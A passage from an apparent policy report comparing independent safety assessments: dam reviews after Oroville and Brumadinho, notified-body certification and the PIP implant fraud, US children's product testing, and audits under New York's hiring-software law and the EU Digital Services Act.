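After the Oroville failure, FERC required an independent investigation. Two professional associations recommended the six investigators, and both FERC and the dam's owner accepted them. In *Independent Forensic Team Report*, Trojanowski, Rigbey and colleagues (2018) blamed a long-term failure by the owner, regulators and the industry to recognise faults in the spillway's design, construction and bedrock. They declined to put the main blame on any one person or organisation.

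The floor of Oroville's spillway chute cracked along the line of the drains soon after construction, and the drains carried a lot of water. Engineers first found the cracks and the flow unusual, but came to see them as normal and as a matter for routine repairs. Later inspectors saw patched concrete that looked much as it had at the previous inspection, without being able to see how thin the slab was above the drains or how poor the rock was below it.

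To find those faults, a consultant would have had to compare the drawings and construction records with modern practice. The investigators saw no sign that anyone had ever done this for the chute, according to KQED's *Oroville Panel Says Dam Officials Missed Clues to Spillway Flaws*.

The reviews did include potential failure modes analyses, which might have uncovered the problem. In these sessions, engineers list the ways a dam could fail and judge which are plausible. Oroville had several between 2004 and 2014. But participants who believe that a chute rests on sound rock tend to dismiss the possibility that water could tear it out, so the analyses were limited by what participants knew about the original construction. A panel that examined the commission's own procedures recommended changes to both these sessions and the five-yearly inspections (FERC, 2018).

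In 2005 three conservation groups asked FERC to make the owner cover the hillside below the emergency spillway with concrete, because they expected it to erode. FERC's engineers thought this unnecessary. The groups were right about the hillside, though they did not foresee the failure of the main chute.

The forensic team also thought the owner had relied too much on regulators and the regulatory process. This is a problem for supporters of mandatory reviews, because an owner that passes every review may conclude that the dam is safe and stop looking for faults itself.

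Nothing in the investigation resembles Namba's email. The consultants had no comparable reason to hide their findings. A critical report would normally have led to recommendations and further study, whereas a Brazilian engineer's refusal would have shut the mine.

### Incentives in one case, scope in the other

The assessor at Brumadinho asked the right question but signed the required safety opinion despite a worrying answer. The Oroville consultants seem to have reported honestly, but the question they addressed was too narrow.

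Brumadinho and Oroville needed different remedies. If the state had assigned and paid the assessor at Brumadinho, as in the Gujarat experiment, Vale could not have moved the work from Potamos to a more accommodating firm. Assigning the consultant would have done little at Oroville, where anyone with the same instructions and the same few days on site would have looked at the same patched concrete. A deeper review of the design might well have saved Oroville's chute, but it would have added little at Brumadinho, where the engineers already had a safety factor too low to justify declaring the dam stable.

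Both owners chose and paid their assessors, so payment by the owner alone cannot explain what happened in Brazil. Vale had far more to lose from an unfavourable opinion than Oroville's owner did, but two cases are too few to determine how much this mattered compared with other differences, such as public ownership or FERC's power to reject a consultant.

### Brazil's reforms and what the declarations now show

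Brazil quickly imposed new rules on mining dams after Brumadinho, mainly through the resolution in ANM (2019). The reforms banned building dams on their own tailings, as was done at Brumadinho, and ordered owners to dismantle existing dams of this type. They also set a minimum safety factor of 1.3 for the undrained calculation, so an engineer can no longer pass a dam at 1.09 by choosing a lower minimum. Owners still hire the engineers. If a stability declaration is missing or late, ANM can immediately bar the dam from use, according to A Província do Pará's *Prazo para envio da Declaração de Condição de Estabilidade de barragens* (2026).

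In 2019, Brazilian federal prosecutors asked a court to make the National Mining Agency (ANM) itself inspect dams, including dangerous ones that engineers had certified as safe, as ((o))eco's *MPF pede à Justiça que obrigue a ANM a fiscalizar as barragens* (2019) reports.

After the Brumadinho collapse, assessors began refusing to declare dams stable. Brasil de Fato reported that in the first round of declarations after the disaster, Brazil's mining agency shut 56 dams, 39 for missing paperwork and 17 for stability problems. Police had arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers within days of the collapse, which gave other engineers a personal reason to be cautious.

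The agency has published results for later rounds, including ANM (2020), ANM (2022), ANM (2023) for March 2023, ANM (2023) for September 2023 and ANM (2024). The table shows how many dams had no favourable declaration and what had happened to the same dams six months earlier.

| Round | No favourable declaration | Had passed six months earlier | Had not passed then either | New to the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
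| March 2020 | 47 | 12 | 34 | 1 |
| September 2022 | 47 | 14 | 32 | 1 |
| March 2023 | 40 | 5 | 34 | 1 |
| September 2023 | 33 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| March 2024 | 35 | 2 | 30 | 3 |

In March 2024, 8% of the dams that needed a declaration lacked a favourable one, down from 11% in March 2020. Most were old cases. The number of dams that lost a favourable declaration fell from 12 or 14 to one or two, perhaps because engineers had already found most of the bad dams, or because assessors had become less strict as memory of the disaster faded. The totals include dams whose owners sent nothing, so they overstate how often engineers refused.

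Cases where a dam gained a favourable declaration are just as hard to interpret. Ten dams without one in March 2022 had one by September, and Minera Brasil (2023) reports another eight between March and September 2023. These 18 dams are the closest the Brazilian figures come to a count of defects found and repaired. Some owners presumably strengthened the dam or lowered the water level, but others may have commissioned better measurements or found an engineer more willing to give a favourable opinion. The agency could help distinguish these explanations by publishing whether each dam's owner had changed assessors.

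At least one unfavourable opinion has led to action. Auditors and designers found that another dam in Brumadinho, owned by Emicon, was only marginally stable, but said the ground had not been investigated enough to be sure. Despite this uncertainty, the agency raised the emergency level from 1 to 2 on a three-step scale, and the city began to notify residents about evacuation, according to Itabira Online. The level has since returned to 1, but in November 2026 the agency was still pressing Emicon to install sirens (Rigueira, 2026, *ANM cobra medidas de segurança em barragem de Brumadinho*).

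Outside mining, coverage is poor. Brazil has almost 30,000 registered dams of all kinds, and for 48% of them officials lack the basic data to decide whether the national safety law applies. Of the 6,609 dams the law covers, only 24% have the safety plan it requires, according to Estado de Minas' *Brasil possui 213 barragens com alto risco de acidentes, diz ANA* (2026). Eighteen dams collapsed in 2025, but no one died. The number of officials who oversee dams has fallen for the first time since Brumadinho, to 333 across 33 institutions, according to Agência Brasil's *Relatório anual de barragens indica 213 estruturas em situação crítica* (2026).

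### The American rule and the tailings standard

FERC revised Part 12D in December 2021, and the changes closely follow the criticism after Oroville. Every second review must now be a comprehensive assessment, so each dam gets one every ten years. The consultants must re-examine the original design and construction, analyse how the dam could fail and estimate the risks. The owner must propose a team whose mix of expertise suits the dam, and FERC must approve it. The reviews in between remain closer to the old inspections.

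Oroville had a fuller review before the rule changed. According to a summary by the California Department of Water Resources (2021), consultants studied documents, inspected the site and drew on risk workshops between November 2018 and May 2020, and concluded that the complex was safe and reliable. The method was much better than before, but the favourable verdict alone does not show that the new kind of review catches more faults.

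The International Council on Mining and Metals responded to Brumadinho by publishing the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020, with the UN Environment Programme and a group of investors. The standard addresses incentives more directly than the American rule. A senior executive, not the purchasing department, must choose the engineer responsible for a dam. Outside reviewers may not carry out two consecutive safety reviews of the same facility, and they must declare in writing that they are avoiding conflicts of interest. The council's members promised to comply at all their facilities by August 2025. But companies still pick their own reviewers, and a company that never signed up can ignore the standard unless a government, lender or investor requires it.

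Better reviews improve safety only if someone makes the repairs. For years FERC told the owner of Edenville Dam in Michigan that its spillways were too small for an extreme flood. The owner did not enlarge them, and in 2018 FERC revoked the licence and oversight passed to the state. The dam failed in May 2020. Investigators found that loose sand in the embankment had liquefied before the water reached the top. The reviewers had correctly identified the undersized spillways but missed the weakness in the embankment that caused the failure.

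### Failures that never happened

Disasters are a badly skewed sample for judging these requirements. If an engineer spots a weak slope and the owner drains the reservoir, nobody appoints a forensic team. The cases investigated in detail are the ones in which the opinion was wrong, too narrow or ignored.

Most dams that collapse have a favourable opinion, but so do most dams, so this does not by itself show that the opinions are poor. In March 2024, 419 Brazilian mining dams had a favourable declaration and 35 did not. If a dam without one were ten times as likely to collapse as a dam with one, the declarations would be very informative, but about 54% of collapses would still happen at dams that had passed (419 out of 419 + 35 × 10). In practice the share would probably be higher, since a refusal can prompt repairs that prevent the collapse.

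## Product safety: third-party certification of medical devices and children's products

A product certifier's opinion covers every copy the maker sells, whereas a dam engineer's covers one structure. The certifier must therefore judge the design and check that the factory follows it. For medical devices, European law gives both tasks to private certifiers. US law on children's products is narrower and requires companies that sell them to have samples tested by a laboratory the government has accepted.

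### How notified bodies work

A medical device sold in the European Union generally needs a CE marking, which indicates that it meets the legal requirements. The rules divide devices into four risk classes, from class I to class III, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains. Makers of most class I products can apply the marking themselves. Makers of riskier devices must first involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices.

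The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees, much as Vale chose and paid the engineers at Brumadinho. The stakes are also similar, because the maker can't sell a high-risk device without the certificate. The state mostly supervises the assessors. A national authority decides whether a notified body is competent, monitors its work and can withdraw its designation, but it doesn't approve each device before sale.

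For the riskiest devices, the notified body examines the design file and the maker's quality system, which covers procedures for buying materials, making the product and inspecting it. The body then returns for surveillance audits. Under the rules in force until 2021, it could do all this without testing a finished product.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone gel breast implants. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In February 2004, after European law moved breast implants into class III, PIP also submitted its design file. TÜV Rheinland certified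 the design 19 days later.

The file specified a gel from the American supplier Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a different gel, which Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* describes as homemade and cheap. TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company audited PIP repeatedly between November 2004 and February 2009 without discovering this. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its employees hid the unapproved gel beforehand. A commercial court later found that TÜV Rheinland had never taken an implant from the production line to analyse its contents.

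The fraud came out because the implants were rupturing at an abnormal rate. Inspectors from the French health products agency visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. Health authorities in France and several other countries advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, since they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud, according to AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018).

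### Whether the auditors could have noticed

TÜV Rheinland called the fraud "undetectable" in a statement to the press. PIP tried to hide it by deleting its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, but it didn't invent purchases of the approved gel to replace them. The records therefore showed purchases of Nusil gel falling sharply from 2002, and none in 2004. PIP made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together.

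TÜV Rheinland argued that nobody could see this mismatch without a complicated reconciliation. PIP bought many materials, including other Nusil products, and made other types of implant. An auditor would have had to identify the relevant orders, calculate how much gel the year's production needed, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland said that auditors had no reason to do this unless they already suspected something.

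This is a fair objection to checking every material at every audit, but it is much less convincing for 2004. If an implant holds 300 grams of gel, 20,000 implants need six tonnes, and PIP had bought none. For stocks to explain this, PIP would have had to start the year with roughly three earlier years' worth of gel, even though its purchases had already collapsed. The auditors had also told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had examined PIP's purchasing department.

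According to the French courts, TÜV Rheinland could easily have confirmed the suspicion by asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered or by visiting without warning. Employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the appeal court concluded that a surprise visit would necessarily have exposed them.

Injuries to patients would have given warning much later. TÜV Rheinland told the court that PIP's cumulative rupture rate was around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers' implants, and rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, an unusual rupture rate would have taken about seven years to appear.

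The appeal court also mentioned that in May 2000 American authorities had refused to allow PIP's implants onto the US market. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody had told it about the refusal. Whether or not the refusal should have alarmed an auditor, it was a second opinion on the same company, and the European system had no reliable way to pass it to the assessor.

### Who pays when a certifier is wrong

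Women with PIP implants could recover little from the bankrupt manufacturer, so many sued TÜV Rheinland. French and German courts initially disagreed. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable even though PIP had deceived it, while every German court that had considered the question had rejected liability, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

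Elisabeth Schmitt, one of the German claimants, had received her implants in 2008. Two courts rejected her claim, and in 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body (CMS, 2017). In February 2017, the EU court confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect the people who receive the device, but left national law to decide whether they can claim damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

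The EU court also held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the maker's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take every step necessary to do its job. An assessor that looks at less finds less evidence and so acquires fewer duties, which rewards ignorance, as the old American patent duty did.

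The Cour de cassation limited this problem in October 2018. TÜV Rheinland's side had stated that it had checked PIP's raw-material records, so the court held that it should have investigated further, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). Under this ruling, an assessor that says it has checked a document is responsible for what the document plainly shows.

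In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate more than 13,000 women, with initial payments of €3,000 each, or at least €39 million in total, as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported. Other French appeal courts ruled very differently that year. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of the judgments from three of them, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*. In the Aix case it upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duty, but sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. The Aix judges had held the company responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted it in November 2004.

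Two further rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable in France for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the facts, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). The process has been slow, however, and damages were still unresolved 13 years after the inspection that exposed PIP.

### What Europe changed

The Commission tightened supervision in 2013, before a new law was in place. Experts from the Commission and other countries began to join national authorities' assessments of notified bodies, which made it harder for a government to be lenient with a local firm. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to each manufacturer at least once every three years. Over the next few years, the number of bodies designated for medical devices fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60, as some lost their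 designation and others gave it up or merged.

A new regulation followed in 2017 and took effect in May 2021. It required stronger clinical evidence and made every notified body reapply for designation. It also made unannounced audits compulsory, but the minimum of one per five-year certification cycle is less frequent than the earlier recommendation.

With one surprise visit at a random time in each five-year cycle, a fraud would last about three years on average before the first visit, whereas PIP's lasted more than seven. The improvement depends on the manufacturer not knowing when the visit will happen, and on auditors comparing what is in the factory with what is in the file.

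The stricter designation process created a shortage of assessors. Few notified bodies had qualified when the regulation took effect, and existing devices also needed new certificates. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices. The EU has extended the deadline for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class, because it feared that hospitals would run out of some of them.

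Certification is also slow. In a Commission survey, 60% of notified bodies said they typically took 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system and product together, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months, according to Instituto Pedro Nunes' *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. PIP's design certificate, by contrast, took less than three weeks. The notified bodies attributed 58% of the time to the manufacturers, who have to answer questions and supply missing evidence. Certification takes this long partly because the reviews are more thorough and partly because companies arrive unprepared.

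It is harder to tell whether the opinions have become more accurate. The Commission concluded in its own evaluation, summarised alongside its 2025 proposal, that the regulation had strengthened oversight and improved evidence. It also found that notified bodies apply the rules differently, which encourages opinion shopping. The European Commission's *Monitoring notified bodies* (2026) reports that national authorities published summaries of their 2025 inspections in July 2026. But this supervision does not replace re-checks like those in Gujarat.

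### The revision now before Parliament

In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the regulation. The proposal would remove the five-year limit on certificates, allow surveillance audits every two years instead of annually where there are no safety concerns, and stop notified bodies from routinely sampling technical files after certification. Notified bodies would carry out unannounced audits only "for-cause", such as after accidents or signs of non-compliance.

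The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) argues that routine surprise visits add little at companies that consistently comply. This is probably true of most visits, because most companies aren't committing fraud, but random visits are useful because they don't require anyone to suspect something first. If PIP's rupture rate was normal until late 2009, accident reports would have triggered a visit only a few months before the French inspectors arrived. For suspicion to trigger an earlier visit, someone would have had to notice the missing gel purchases, and the auditors who examined the purchasing department did not.

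The savings from this change are also small. The Commission expects halving the number of unannounced audits to save €62.7 million a year, about 2% of the €3.3 billion that the whole package would save, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*. The €62.7 million estimate is shaky because it doesn't match the Commission's figure of €200 million for the current cost. Half of that would be €100 million a year if the figure is annual, or €20 million a year if it covers a five-year cycle. Ending the routine sampling of files would save far more, about €1.1 billion a year.

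In July 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the German testing companies' association, warned in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that largely abolishing unannounced audits would endanger patients. Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), from the European association of notified bodies, would instead tie the frequency of audits, surprise visits and file sampling to the level of risk. Both groups represent firms that sell audits, so they have an interest in more of them, but the history of PIP supports their case for surprise visits.

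The proposal would also strengthen supervision. Joint teams that include foreign experts would help monitor each notified body at least every two years, replacing the full reassessment every five years. The Commission could also set notified bodies' fees. But European makers would still choose their assessor, unlike the plants in the Gujarat reform, and could pick a lenient body over a strict one even if both charged the same.

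The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier assessments, including those from other countries, instead of asking for new paperwork. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with national governments would follow.

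### Optional private review in the United States

US law keeps the final decision with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since the late 1990s, makers of many low- and medium-risk devices have been able to hire an accredited private organisation to review their application first. The programme covers the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The private reviewer sends the FDA a recommendation, and the agency has 30 days to decide, compared with a usual target of 90 days of agency time for applications that go straight to it. Class III devices, such as silicone breast implants, are outside the programme and go directly to the agency.

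Companies have sent only a small percentage of 510(k) applications to private reviewers, although doing so avoids the FDA's fee and might get them a faster answer. A major reason was that FDA staff often found the private reviews incomplete or poorly documented and repeated much of the work, so companies paid for a review and still had to wait for the FDA's. In an agreement with industry that took effect in 2017, the FDA promised to train and audit the reviewers so that it could stop routinely repeating their work.

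The FDA also committed to publishing performance figures for individual reviewers, such as how long their applications take. These figures help a company choose a fast reviewer, but they don't show how often a reviewer recommended a device that the FDA should have refused. A reviewer could improve its times by writing clearer reports or by accepting only devices that are easy to review.

The American arrangement limits the damage a lenient reviewer can do, because the reviewer only advises the FDA. The FDA can also see weak work that a European authority might discover only at its next inspection of the notified body. But close checking by the FDA removes most of the benefit of using outside reviewers.

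### Lead paint and the 2008 law

In June 2007 the American company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million wooden Thomas & Friends railway toys because their paint contained too much lead, which can damage a child's brain. In August Mattel recalled nearly a million Fisher-Price toys in the United States for the same reason, and more recalls followed. Factories in China had made the toys.

Lead paint on toys had been illegal in the United States since 1978, so a standard already existed when the recalls happened. But companies had relied on suppliers and their own checks, and no outside party had to test the toys before they were sold.

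Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and set a new limit for lead in the material underneath, which has been 100 parts per million since August 2011. It also required outside testing of products intended for children aged 12 or under. The maker or importer must send samples to a laboratory accepted by the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and certify that the product passed. The maker or importer must test again after any material change to the product, and periodically while production continues.

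The company still chooses and pays the laboratory, and can even own it under stricter conditions. The CPSC must approve such a "firewalled" laboratory by formal order, after finding that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must shield its results from pressure by the parent company, and its staff must be able to report attempted interference to the CPSC confidentially. Mattel was among the first companies to obtain this approval for its own laboratories, soon after the recalls that had helped bring about the law.

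A firewall protects a laboratory's employees from direct instructions better than from subtler pressure, since they may still know which result the company would like. But an independent laboratory that depends on a large toymaker for repeat business faces similar pressure. Who owns the laboratory matters less here than in dam safety, because the regulator can test the same toy and compare the results.

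The law also made it illegal to issue a false certificate or unduly influence a laboratory, and it allows the CPSC to withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory that yields to such influence. It raised the maximum civil penalty to $15 million for a related series of violations. These powers help deter American importers from breaking the law, but they are harder to use against a factory or laboratory abroad, for which losing access to the US market may be the main punishment.

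### Why fewer recalls do not settle the matter

The CPSC counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year, 50 in 2009 and 34 in 2011. This is limited evidence for compulsory testing, because 88% of the fall had happened by September 2009. By then the CPSC required outside tests for lead in paint on products made after 21 December 2008, but it had postponed most of the other testing requirements. Outside testing for lead in the underlying material became enforceable only at the end of 2011.

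Early paint testing may well have helped reduce recalls. But recalls were unusually high at the start because the scandal had sent companies and regulators looking for bad toys, and the number would probably have fallen once they had cleared the backlog. Large retailers were also demanding more tests of their own, and a recession reduced toy sales. The new limits also make recall counts harder to compare over time, because a toy with 300 parts per million of lead in its paint became illegal only in August 2009.

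The number of recalls also depends on how hard the regulator looks for unsafe products. A year with few recalls could mean safer toys or fewer inspections. Many recalls concern dangers other than lead, such as small parts that a child could choke on, so the total is a poor guide to lead hazards.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of compulsory testing. The staggered start dates offered a good opportunity to do so. Researchers could have bought toys at random before and after each date, measured the lead themselves, and compared products that needed an outside test with similar ones that did not yet need one. Such a study would also have shown how often the accepted laboratories passed a toy that failed a second test.

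### The cost for small makers

A laboratory charges about the same to test a toy whether the maker sells 50 or 50,000. Tests costing $500 add $10 to each toy in a batch of 50 but only one cent in a batch of 50,000. The companies behind the 2007 recalls could easily afford this, but people who made wooden toys or children's clothes at home could not. These home producers campaigned against the law, although nobody had blamed them for the lead.

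The CPSC exempted materials it knew to be low in lead, such as untreated wood and cotton, and allowed makers to rely on tests of components. A button manufacturer can test its buttons once for many clothing companies. In 2011 Congress also relieved small makers of some outside testing. At first, a company qualified if it had no more than $1 million in annual sales and made no more than 7,500 units of the product. Qualifying companies still have to meet the safety limits and get outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts.

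These exemptions are more sensible than a simple size threshold because they remove tests with predictable results and keep those where a small maker's product could harm a child as much as a large maker's.

### Measurable limits and complex designs

A laboratory that measures lead is relatively easy to supervise. The limit is a number, the method is standard, and a regulator can buy the same toy and send it to a second laboratory. If the first reported 20 parts per million and the second finds 2,000, somebody has made a serious mistake or lied. The possibility of such a check gives the first laboratory good reason to be careful, even when the client pays for the test.

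A notified body often has no such number to report. It has to decide whether the clinical evidence for a new implant is good enough, or whether another device is similar enough to it. Competent assessors can disagree on these questions, so a different second opinion does not necessarily prove that the first was wrong. An authority can judge the work only by reading the reasoning, which requires its own experts. The FDA's experience with private reviewers suggests that checking the reasoning can take nearly as much effort as doing the review.

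But a measurable limit does not help if the sample differs from what the factory sells. A toymaker can submit a carefully made sample, then switch to cheaper paint. PIP did much the same with its gel, and the deception did not involve any difficult question of design. A laboratory could have compared the contents of an implant with the approved gel, but the certification rules did not require anyone to send an implant for testing.

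## Required audits of hiring software and online platforms

New York City's law on hiring software and the European Union's law on large online platforms give auditors no standard as firm as the lead limit for toys. New York City tells auditors what to calculate but sets no passing score. The European Union gives platforms a long list of duties and mostly lets the platforms and their auditors decide how to measure compliance.

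### New York's hiring law

Many employers use software to rank or reject job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and put into effect in July 2023, bars employers from using some of this software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

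The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%). The ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely for discrimination. The tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8. Auditors also calculate ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and ethnicity.

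Local Law 144 does not adopt the 0.8 threshold. An employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, and DCWP's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and the threat of discrimination claims to discourage employers from using them.

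The calculation also depends a good deal on judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that auditors must decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data, so an employer's posted ratio may mostly describe other companies' applicants.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered

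DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. An employer that gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 40% to an interview and 20% to qualifications needs no audit, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. If the employer raised the score's weight to 45% and cut the interview's to 35%, it would need one.

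Outsiders cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer can also avoid the requirement by slightly adjusting the weights or describing its hiring process differently.

### The search for posted audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how many employers had posted an audit a few months after the law took effect. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

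Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

The compliance rate could be higher than this 5%, because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers needed an audit. If only 20 used a covered tool, the 14 posted audits would mean 70% complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 7%. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have put the report somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can identify employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law.

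The audits that employers posted were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit business said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but took it down before the students began their search.

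An employer with a poor result has good reason to hide it. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation in New York costs at most $547,500 a year, but a posted ratio of 0.7 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Companies accused of patent infringement faced a similar choice, since disclosing a lawyer's opinion could also help their opponents. Even accurate audits would give the public a misleading picture of hiring software if employers posted only the favourable ones.

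The law did little for the applicants it was meant to inform. Even the students, who had training and knew what to look for, often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. They did learn of one employer that used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs because of the law.

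### The Comptroller's review

New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations that DCWP had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller reviewed the regulator, not the auditors, so the findings do not show whether the bias audits were accurate.

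DCWP relied on complaints from the public and received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to complain about hiring software, the city sent only three to the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Better call handling would not have helped much, because applicants can't complain about software if they don't know an employer used it.

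DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The extra staff will make the most difference if they demand internal records from employers that consider themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, though WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas.

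Posted ratios also matter more legally than before. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to recognise claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. State courts had largely accepted such claims already, but the federal government was retreating from them. The amendment gives employers more reason to fix a biased tool, but also to keep an unfavourable audit off their websites.

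### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties, including yearly audits, on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify, so a company can't declare itself exempt as a New York employer can. As a result, coverage is nearly complete. All 19 services that needed an audit in the first round published one in 2024, and by December 2025 so had 23 of the 25 in the second round, all except the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT in August 2026, so they will need audits too.

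Article 37 of the act requires the audit. The auditor checks whether the service meets its many duties, including handling reports of illegal content properly, explaining its decisions to users, keeping a public archive of advertisements and protecting minors. The service must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or civic debate.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but it must give the auditor access to documents, staff, algorithms and test systems. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditor needs a high, though not absolute, level of confidence before reaching one of three conclusions on each duty:

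- Positive means that the platform complied.
- Positive with comments means that it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements.
- Negative means that it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must publish the report and reply to the auditor's recommendations, with reasons for any it rejects.

### What the auditors concluded

The table gives the results of the first two rounds. The percentages come from *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, which is one of the auditors.

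| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 or 18 | 19 |
| Any other result, including no overall opinion | 3 or 1 | 4 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two counts for 2024 come from different sources. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative opinions, while KPMG's figure of 84% works out at 16. In 2025 the streaming site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Some services had not published their third-round reports by 1 December 2026.

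The overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a platform complies. If a platform has 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it has about a 5% chance of avoiding a negative opinion (0.94⁵⁰). Almost every platform will then get a negative opinion, even if it meets nearly all its duties.

Conclusions on individual duties are more informative. The share of negative conclusions about recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25% in 2024, depending on the duty, to zero in 2025. But the share rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they reported and how to challenge the decision.

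The apparent fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may not reflect better compliance. The percentages add up to 100 in each year, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The negative share would therefore also fall if auditors stopped reaching conclusions on the duties that platforms are most likely to fail.

The counts can also include a single failure several times. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the act, and KPMG applied it to every duty within the article. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of them in 2025, with the same auditor.

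### Where auditors declined to conclude

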